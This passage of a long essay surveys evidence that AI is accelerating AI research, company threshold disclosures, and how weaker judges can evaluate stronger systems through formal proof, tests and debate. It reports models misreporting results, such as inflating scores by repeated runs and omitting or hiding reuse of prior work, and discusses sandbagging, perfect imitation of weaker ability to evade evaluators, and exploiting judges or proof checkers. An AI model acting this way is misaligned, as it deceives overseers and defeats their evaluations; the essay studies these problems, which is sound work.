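Suppose better algorithms and more training chips each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double total progress while chips still contribute one unit, algorithms must contribute three. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and researchers get no extra chips for experiments, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of research labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour. Cotra estimates that four to nine times the labour is needed. She very tentatively raises this to about ten, because months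 of faster progress have already used up some of the easier ideas.

The same reasoning explains why earlier estimates of AI's effect on progress were so low. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from earlier in 2026, put the speed-up at 1.6 times in engineering but only 1.15 or 1.2 times in overall progress.

Cotra notes that in informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. This matches her estimate but is weak support for it. Staff voted with emoji on the company's chat system, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. A more careful survey of 130 employees in March had found a median of about four times.

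Cotra writes that if the speed-up keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation holds only if AI's contribution keeps growing faster than ideas get harder to find, which a year of test scores cannot establish.

### Whether AI caused the speed-up

The main sceptical reading is that Anthropic was catching up with an advance OpenAI had already made. In 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement to work through problems step by step. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that several measures of capability began to rise clearly faster at about that time. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, observes that this acceleration was almost entirely OpenAI's. Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled only in late 2025, so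 each company seems to have doubled its pace once. If reasoning had caused one doubling and AI assistance another, the industry's best models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, but they are not improving that quickly.

This reading would also explain why METR's estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The wider comparison period would already have contained OpenAI's faster progress. METR itself suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

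METR's view is consistent with much of this, because it attributes a large part of the late 2025 acceleration to other factors, and most of the acceleration to AI only after that. The steady trend through the unreleased models cannot show whether AI assistance caused the acceleration, since reasoning training also had a lasting effect on OpenAI's pace of progress. A further acceleration at a company that already had reasoning models would be better evidence for the effect of AI assistance.

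### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI's data may contain one. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record of how well the company's models predict text they have not seen, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. To calculate it, researchers take the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, then average the results. A model that predicts better has a lower loss.

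overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. If the logarithms are natural ones, which is usual, the typical probability given to the correct next piece of text rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss record of 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

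That does not mean AI progress became seven times as fast. Loss measures only the first stage of training, and OpenAI's models improved a great deal from 2023 to 2025 while their loss hardly changed. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The test text was also a small sample, taken from OpenAI's own code. Ord was concerned that the sudden bend in the line might be an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

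Even if the bend is real, AI may not have caused it. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its first stage of training for about two years. The model released around March 2026 then put two years of human research to use at once, and the company could quickly use computing power that it hadn't been able to use well before. gw calls this the explanation that others have to beat. It requires nothing unusual, and if it is right, the decline in loss will slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. If loss is still falling at the new rate in late 2027, the backlog will be a much less convincing explanation.

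Pachocki expects AI to matter more. He thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one AI brought to mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

### A research project without human help

Epoch AI tested directly whether AI could do a piece of AI research alone (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a new method for the later stage of training. Epoch judged their work against self-distillation policy optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method, and Epoch cut off their internet access. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time, and had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide when to stop.

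Neither model came close to matching the human method's gain. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower and seemed to copy earlier work. When Epoch compared the methods at similar running times and excluded gains that broke the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%.

The models also misreported what they had done. Both repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by luck, and their notes show that they recognised this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's omitted them. Epoch's researchers had to check every result by hand, which uses up some of the time that automation saves.

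Newer models that had apparently memorised the human paper did better but still failed to match its results. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. These models did not need to come up with the idea, so carrying it out was evidently an obstacle too.

Epoch's result is compatible with METR's, because Epoch tested whether AI can replace a research team, while METR measured how fast a research team with AI improves its models. AI's failure in Epoch's test is evidence against the claim that it can already do the research alone, but the test didn't measure how much AI speeds up human researchers. Epoch tested only public models, on a single invention, and companies have stronger models in-house. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but add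 that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

### Who declares a threshold crossed

Anthropic has defined its own threshold, called "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. According to Cotra's summary, the version in force since July 2026 has two conditions. The company must observe or expect overall capabilities advancing at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from growth in computing power or other inputs.

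Doubling a company's pace differs from all four meanings of the threshold in the previous section. AI could double the pace without starting self-sustaining acceleration. A company could also pass the point of self-sustaining acceleration well before its pace had doubled, since a loop that is only just strong enough to sustain itself builds up slowly. But a company can at least try to measure the doubling.

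In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report covering February to July. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which Brinsa describes. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

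The published sentence accurately reported the central estimate but omitted that the company was almost at its own threshold and thought it might have crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold by then.

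In the same week, Anthropic said in its share offering filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra compared METR's assessment with the wording of the policy and concluded that the company had already met the threshold.

The policy's wording supports Cotra. It counts an acceleration that the company merely expects, and requires only that AI be a plausible cause, which METR's estimate of 80% easily satisfies. Two details count against her. The policy compares progress with the fastest sustained rate in the past, and METR noted that a slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could have made the later increase look larger. The policy also refers to overall capabilities, while METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks. The public evidence supports "plausibly crossed" but nothing stronger, though even that is more than Anthropic told the public in August.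 Published estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of analysis largely determines whether the threshold appears to have been crossed.

Anthropic's earlier report had a similar problem. In February, the company argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, partly because of evidence that had appeared since, but found that the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse answer options and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

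In both reports, an outside reviewer agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic had made a weaker case than it claimed, or had described its position too reassuringly. Two reports are too few to prove a bias, and no reviewer accused the company of bad faith. Still, its frankest public statement came in a share-offering document, where American law can make a company liable for leaving out material risks. This suggests AI companies describe their progress more candidly when they could be held liable for omissions.

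### Reasons for caution and for redaction

The companies have legitimate reasons to be slow to declare that they have crossed a threshold. By August, Anthropic's models scored too close to the maximum on its best task-based tests for the tests to distinguish between them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes the company as noticeably less sure of its "low" risk rating as a result. METR has the same difficulty. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

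Anthropic also had the right to remove non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it aimed to redact confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is both commercial and safety-related, because publishing how to speed up AI research would help every competitor do it.

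Outsiders cannot check the most important part of the argument, which is whether bottlenecks will stop a doubled pace from going on to triple. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR wrote that the redactions left the public relying on its judgement more than would be ideal.

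OpenAI weighed the same considerations differently when it published its loss record. Pachocki accepted that the figures would show competitors more clearly where the company stood, but he thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. His decision shows that a leading company can release some internal measures of progress. It does not show that Anthropic should have published everything, because a single number for each model reveals much less than a description of the methods behind it. Lorica reports that Anthropic's chief scientist had shared the same kind of measurements by early December.

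Outside evaluators still depend on the companies' permission. Partway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and safer. METR disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed the work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

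Getting permission also takes time. Sixteen weeks after 15 July, METR published its judgement on the models Anthropic had on that date. If Anthropic was already working at twice its old pace, it made as much progress in those weeks as it used to make in more than seven months.

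## What it takes to judge a mind more capable than one's own

METR's reviews of Anthropic mostly concerned how capable the company's models were and how fast they were improving. People may also need to know whether a particular proof or program a machine produces is right, and what the machine's goals are. Each of these judgements needs different evidence, and someone can be good at one and bad at the others. The members of a chess club can find out in an evening that a visitor plays better than any of them. They may still not know which of the visitor's moves were mistakes, or whether the visitor came to enjoy the game or to win money from them later.

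### Predicting the result without the moves

The Elo system gives each chess player a rating based on past results. A player who leads by d rating points can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. The expected score is about 0.91 for a lead of 400 and about 0.99 for a lead of 800. A spectator who barely knows the rules can use ratings to predict the winner but not the moves. Anyone who could reliably predict a stronger player's moves could play them and be just as strong.

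Yudkowsky has often used this example to explain what people can know about a superintelligence. The prediction works because everyone knows what a tournament player wants. It fails if the stronger player is letting a child win, or is a hustler who loses the first game on purpose to raise the stakes for the second. Similarly, people who know a very capable machine's aim can expect it to succeed, perhaps by means they would never have thought of. If they don't know the aim, they can expect only that the machine will achieve it, whatever it is. Not knowing is more dangerous when the machine is more capable, since a weak machine with a bad aim would mostly fail.

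### Choosing between experts

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He considered five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, the opinion of people who assess experts (including the bodies that award degrees), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Goldman was writing about human experts, whose advantage over a novice is mostly training. Most of these kinds of evidence are weaker when the expert is a machine much more capable than any of its judges.

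A novice who can't follow an argument can still notice whether one expert answers another's objections, and how readily. Goldman worried that a quick, smooth reply might show only skill in debating. The worry is greater with language models, because developers train them partly on people's approval of their answers. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues point out in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that this training leaves the remaining errors mostly where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

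Agreement among experts is strong evidence only if they reach their views separately. Suppose a novice has no opinion on a yes-or-no question, and each expert is right 80% of the time. One expert's "yes" makes the odds 4 to 1 in favour. If five experts each reach "yes" independently, the odds are 4^5, or 1,024, to 1. If four of them just repeat the fifth, the odds are still 4 to 1. Goldman's example of such repetition was a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. Five copies of one AI model are close to that case, and models from different companies have learned from much of the same text.

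Credentials work because the examiners know enough to examine the candidate. Nobody knows enough to examine a machine that surpasses every person in its field, so other machines would have to do it, and someone would have to vouch for those. Evidence about a machine's interests is no easier to get. A novice can discover that a tobacco company pays one of two doctors, but a machine's judges are still trying to find out what its aims are. They can learn what its makers wanted, but training may have produced something different.

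Of the ways novices judge experts, checking track records carries over best to machines. Goldman observed that a novice may be unable to check a claim at one time but able to check it easily at another. Few people can calculate the date of an eclipse, but anyone can look up on the predicted day to see whether it happens. An AI system that has repaired hundreds of security flaws has a similarly checkable record. But the record covers only work that somebody could check, and it is most informative about similar work. A machine with an aim its makers would reject would also have a reason to behave well until it had more to gain from misbehaving than from keeping its good reputation. Records also take time to build, and companies replace their models every few months.

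### Checking and finding

In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2^67 − 1 is not prime by working out on a blackboard that it equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Finding the factors had reportedly taken him three years of Sundays, but checking them took only a few minutes of multiplication that a patient schoolchild could have done.

Cole's audience didn't need to be as good at factoring as he was, or to trust him. This is the main reason to think people can judge work they could never have produced, but it doesn't apply to all work. If a grandmaster announces checkmate in two moves, a beginner can check every reply and confirm it. If the grandmaster instead makes a quiet move that will matter thirty moves later, the beginner has no short list of replies to check, and confirming that the move is best may be as hard as choosing it.

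### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematical proof is the strongest example of work that is easier to check than to produce. In an extreme case, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, a formula closely tied to the prime numbers. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, every zero is supposed to have real part 1/2, which limits how irregularly the primes can be spread.

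He released the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The proof had about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. A person reading at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need more than twenty years to finish it.

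Computers needed much less. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checking program accepted the whole proof in under half an hour. Rubinstein ran separate checks at the University of Waterloo and found that the proof assumed nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The day after the release, the maintainers of Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

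A checker can have faults too. Lean relies on a small program, the kernel, to approve every proof, and in *Riemann con leche* Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in such programs in 2026. Some people began to wonder whether an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof, though Breitner had not seen one try without being told to. He wrote a new checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. This checker approved the Riemann proof, and so did several other checkers written by different people in different programming languages. They all worked on an inert copy, which malicious code in the original files could not affect. The result would therefore be just as secure if Claude had been trying to deceive everyone.

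The computers confirmed that the code proves a certain formal statement, but people had to confirm that the statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about learning Lean, shows how this can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is 3 or more. The post gives code that seems to state this but covers all of Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the coded statement is false, but Lean still accepts it as a statement. This slip would do little damage, because nobody could prove a false statement. A slip that makes a statement easier than intended is worse, because a machine might then prove it and seem to have solved the original problem.

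People could be confident in the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described it more than a year before the proof existed, so nobody could have shaped the statement to suit the proof. Experts in Lean and number theory had examined it, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

Other theorems are harder to state. At the time of Xena's post, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, depended on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that were not yet in Mathlib. An AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups depended on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results, 290 of them with Lean code. In about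 38 of those, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed could easily have assumed so.

People therefore have more to check when the statement and its definitions are longer, but a longer proof adds almost nothing to their work. They could rely on theorems from a machine vastly better than they are at mathematics, as long as they understood what it had been asked to prove.

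### Knowing that something is true and understanding it

Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge published no paper explaining the proof in ordinary language. McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard in *After the heroes* as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Ten weeks earlier, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had objected to this kind of progress in a joint declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accepted that AI could solve major problems, but wrote that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for the real goal, understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign that someone had understood something new. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the solution until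 students could learn it from a textbook. The signatories feared a flood of "true/false" answers that nobody had understood, discussed or simplified.

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight, so a text that nobody can follow doesn't count as one. That is a reasonable view of what mathematicians want from proofs, but it gives no reason to doubt that the Riemann hypothesis is true. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that the human proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages by many people over decades, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Mathematicians were therefore relying on results that none of them fully understood long before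 AI proved any such results.

People who have a machine's answer without understanding it are less able to judge the machine. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people who lack understanding tend to ask the wrong question. Suppose a town asks a machine to prove that a bridge can carry 40 tonnes. The proof is correct, but the town never learns that the real danger was the wind. Someone who understood bridges would have asked about it. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, likewise warns that a valid proof may "faithfully answer a badly specified question".

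### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Experts reliably agree on whether someone has proved a theorem, but they may reasonably disagree about what a research paper implies. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute call the first kind of task crisp and the second fuzzy, and they use the distinction to explain why judging a machine's aims is so much harder than checking its proofs.

Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Nobody can write down exact rules for what counts as a bus in a photograph, but people recognise one when they see it. Fuzzy tasks become a serious problem when human judgement is also systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, although they had little evidence for it. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 eventually led them to abandon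 the idea. They could correct the mistake because experiments kept exposing it, and their belief did little harm in the meantime.

Judging what a machine aims at is a fuzzy task of this harder kind. A direct test would give the machine a real chance to do serious harm, which nobody can safely do with a very capable system. Researchers therefore use indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty, studies of weaker models and probes of a model's internal workings. They then have to judge how much they can infer from this evidence about what the machine would do with real power, which is also a fuzzy task. If they are too optimistic, they may find out only after releasing a dangerous machine. Bowkis and colleagues worry that the same problem could produce misleading safety assessments when AI does the research.

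It would help if people could make the question about aims precise, as Lean did for the Riemann hypothesis. But number theorists agreed on what the hypothesis meant long before anyone proved it, while there is no generally accepted definition of an acceptable aim, or even of harm. Any formal version of the question would be open to mistakes like the zero in the Fermat example, and there would be no shared library of trusted definitions to build on.

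Smaller questions can be made precise. Park proposes that when AI systems do consequential reasoning, people should require them to state the claims a decision depends on in a form that a computer can check. A proof that a program never sends data over the network would be valuable regardless of the goals of the machine that wrote it. This would let people safely get a lot of use out of a machine they did not trust, but only for work whose requirements they could write down completely.

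### What tests can show about ability

Judging ability looks easier, since people can set a test and mark it, but tests give only lower bounds. A pass shows that a machine can do something, while a failure may mean that the examiners asked badly or that the machine held back. Even well-informed people can set the upper limit too low. Zador reports in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that in October 2026, five weeks before the proof appeared, Terence Tao, one of the signatories of the declaration, said on a podcast that AI still couldn't touch the Riemann hypothesis, and that people and AI together might make further progress on it around 2050.

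Mahran (2026) argues in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that part of the problem lies with the evaluator. His theory starts from the principle that nobody can judge a difference they can't perceive. Every evaluator sorts what it meets into groups whose members look the same to it, and must treat each group's members alike. Mathematicians call such a sorting a partition.

Suppose a wine judge can tell red from white but can't tell one red from another. If a candidate can't tell red from white, the judge will notice, because the candidate will give the same answer for both. But a candidate who can also name the vineyard can answer like someone who knows only red from white, and nothing in those answers would reveal the extra skill to the judge.

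Let A be the evaluator and B the machine being tested. B is at least as sharp as A if B can tell apart every pair of inputs that A can. Mahran proves that such a B can behave exactly as an equal of A would, and can pass any test A can grade, provided every question has an acceptable answer. If B confuses two inputs that A can tell apart, and no answer is acceptable for both, B must get one of them wrong. A thorough test can therefore show that B makes every distinction A makes, but it can't show that B makes no others.

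The purest test of this kind is what Mahran calls the echo test, in which A sends B an input and accepts any reply that A can't distinguish from it. No other test that A can grade reveals more about which distinctions B draws. But an evaluator who treated failure as a sign of concealment would do worse than by guessing. If the evaluator tried every input, the test would flag all the machines that really were weaker and none of the sharper ones that were perfectly imitating the evaluator's equal.

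Harder questions don't help expose a machine that is imitating a weaker one, because they don't improve the evaluator's perception. A more perceptive evaluator can catch an imperfect imitation, but no evaluator who sees only behaviour can detect an exact one. Companies that want to show that a new model lacks some dangerous ability therefore can't rely on good test results alone, since they would also have to assume that the model was cooperating.

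The theory covers only the distinctions a machine can draw, which are necessary but not sufficient for doing a task. A program that copies its input would pass the echo test but might be useless for everything else. The proofs also show that perfect concealment is possible in principle, not that any machine can achieve it. A machine would have to know how the evaluator sees things and work out the right imitation, and current models often fail when they try to hide poor effort from a monitor.

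People can also examine a machine's internal workings. In one set of experiments that Mahran discusses, researchers added random noise to the internal numbers of several language models. Noise makes an ordinary model perform worse, but when the models had been instructed to underperform, it improved their performance in all 17 combinations of model and test. The noise probably disrupted the deliberate underperformance before it destroyed the underlying skill. Using several evaluators with different blind spots also helps, because together they can notice more than any one of them, and a record that the machine cannot alter, such as a system log, limits what it can hide. All three methods add information that the machine did not select, whereas a fuller explanation written by the machine does not.

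A machine that only pretends to share its makers' aims could answer every question as an honest one would. To tell them apart, the makers would have to examine the machine's internal workings or observe it in a situation it did not recognise as a test.

### Decisions beyond human concepts

A machine might also act on ideas that people do not have. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes an October 2026 meeting where a working group tried to list the conditions for starting recursive self-improvement sensibly. Suggestions ranged from reducing software vulnerabilities to ensuring that AI would not take over most of the universe by sending out space probes. Conitzer, a game theorist and AI researcher, thinks the proposals varied so widely because people were imagining different outcomes.

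He distinguishes three levels. The mildest is a much more capable version of today's AI, which hacks computers and proves theorems far more easily but mostly stays in the digital world. At the middle level, AI also acts directly in the physical world, perhaps by running factories and robots, but still reasons in terms people can understand. At the highest level, AI understands the world so differently that people see things changing around them but cannot understand what is happening.

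Conitzer compares this last situation to asking a dog whether to move to Japan or to Turkey. A dog can show whether it wants dinner or a walk first, but it has no idea what a country is, and it would understand very little of the move even afterward. An owner who sincerely wanted its opinion could not get a useful one. People in the dog's position would be unable to judge a machine's important decisions, even if the machine was honest and did its best to consult them. In Mahran's terms, they could not draw the distinctions the decisions depended on.

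Conitzer doesn't predict that this will happen. He doubts that anyone has thought hard enough about which level to expect, and believes people need to think about it more clearly before they start the process.

One reply is that people are not in the dog's position, because human intelligence is universal. The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can eventually understand anything that can be understood, even if they are slow. A good argument supports part of this view. With enough paper and patience, a person can carry out by hand any procedure that a computer can, and no dog can do that. People can also invent new concepts, write them down and teach them to others, so a later generation may learn in school what an earlier one found baffling.

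The weeks after the Riemann proof offer some support. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of the proof of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. By then Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide in the style of ordinary number theory. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) followed on 2 December with a short derivation. Rubinstein's guide still depended on thirteen unproved hypotheses, and Holtz left one essential estimate underived, but this was rapid progress on a proof that had seemed unreadable. AI did part of the work, since three AI systems helped Rubinstein write his guide. Sernau's version required no trust in the AI that helped write it, because the same programs could check it, whereas an AI's explanation of its own aims would have no such check.

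Conitzer is unsure about universality for another reason. People can predict the results of experiments in quantum physics, but he suspects that the subject may already be at the limit of what they can grasp intuitively. He imagines an alien that can predict the outcome of any experiment in ordinary mechanics but has so little feeling for the subject that it could never think of the wheel. The example shows that one can follow every step of a calculation without seeing what it makes possible, and judging a plan requires some ability to see this. The gap needn't be permanent, though, since the alien might eventually think of the wheel or learn about it from someone else.

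Even if people can eventually understand anything, the time it takes matters. Suppose mathematicians need a year to understand one major result, and machines produce ten a year. After a decade, people will have understood ten results out of a hundred. This backlog is tolerable in mathematics, because the other ninety results are true anyway and nobody has to act on them before understanding them. The decision whether to let a machine design its successor is different, because people have to make it before the successor exists.

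## Experiments on judging stronger systems

Nobody can measure how often people would decide correctly about a superintelligence before they understand its work, but researchers can already have a weaker judge evaluate a stronger system and count the judge's mistakes. Most of these experiments test scalable oversight, methods that help people or weaker AI systems judge work they could not judge unaided.

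Researchers usually pick questions whose answers they already know and hide the answers from the judge, often along with some of the knowledge needed to find them. They then let a stronger system help the judge and measure how often the judge is right. They compare this score with what the judge scores alone and what someone with the missing knowledge scores. If judges get 60% right alone and 75% with help, and experts get 90%, the help has closed half of the gap between judges and experts.

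In 2021 Cotra proposed a type of experiment now called sandwiching, in which the AI system is more capable than its judges but less capable than the experts who mark the result. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test. People who discussed difficult questions with an unreliable chatbot did much better than either they or the chatbot did alone. An unreliable adviser can therefore still be useful, at least when it hasn't been told to argue for a wrong answer.

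### Debates in front of a weaker judge

In a debate, two copies of an AI system argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018. They hoped that a judge who could not find the right answer alone would recognise it when each debater had a strong incentive to point out the other's errors.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about science-fiction stories. Only the debaters could read the story. They could quote it to the judge, and a tool marked the quotations that really appeared in the text. For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI adviser, an arrangement called consultancy. The adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half of the time.

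| Help the judge had | People | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One AI adviser | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |
| The story itself | 89% | 92.5% |

The 89% comes from readers in an earlier study, and Khan and colleagues expected people to do at least that well on the questions they had selected. Even if readers of the story answered every question correctly, debate would still have closed 70% of the gap for human judges.

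In a further result relevant to training, AI judges of debates became more accurate when the researchers selected for more persuasive arguments, while AI judges who heard a single adviser became less accurate. Persuasive skill helped the debater with the right answer more than it helped the opponent, but a lone adviser with the wrong answer had nobody to contradict it.

These judges lacked only access to the story. The AI judges were otherwise about as capable as the debaters, and the verified quotations gave every judge some solid evidence. Without those quotations, a debater could have made up a different story in which its answer was right.

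Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also tested debate without hidden texts in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They used nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and college-level science, and mostly had weaker AI models judge stronger ones. Judges again did better with debate than with a single adviser. But where no text was hidden, debate gave them little or no advantage over answering the question alone. Where there was a hidden article, judges did best when they could read it themselves. Much of the gain in the earlier experiment therefore probably came from learning facts from a text the judge could not see, which is easier than following an argument beyond the judge's ability.

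Kenton and colleagues also studied an adviser that argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. The adviser was right on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task, but judges found it about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. In a debate, judges caught many more of the wrong choices, although they also rejected somewhat more of the right ones. Training a model on verdicts like these would be more likely to reward a single adviser's mistakes than a debater's.

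### Newer debates with human judges

Kenton's experiments used AI models in place of human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) returned to human judges, recruiting 507 for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The questions covered scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about. About half of the participants began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed, and then had to choose between two more specific claims on the same subject. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters.

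Reading a debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. They started below 50% because so many held a belief that pointed them to the wrong claim. A single adviser made no significant difference to accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The improvement is encouraging, but 57.6% is a poor score on a choice between two answers. That is 53 correct judges out of 92, and guessing could easily produce that result. Grouping judges and weighting their votes by confidence raised accuracy to 65.3%. Discussing the question after the debate did not improve accuracy. As in Khan's experiment, judges who were confident after a debate were right more often, so a company could act on confident verdicts and send the rest for further checking.

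The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The comparison with people is a little unfair because the two larger models started with much less room to improve. Still, a developer who replaced human judges with cheaper AI judges could not assume that debate would also help the AI judges.

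More recent work uses debate to train models. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a weak judge grades a stronger model's answers after seeing a critic's argument about them. Carro and colleagues' review of the field mentions one experiment in which training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, although the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The review also mentions an experiment in which debate training reduced cheating for reward, compared with ordinary training on AI feedback.

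Most people who consult a chatbot hear only one side. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that when listeners had little confidence in their own answers, AI systems were equally persuasive whether their claims were true or false. People who were already confident of the truth could mostly resist false claims, but they needed advice least. Participants gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

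### Training on human approval

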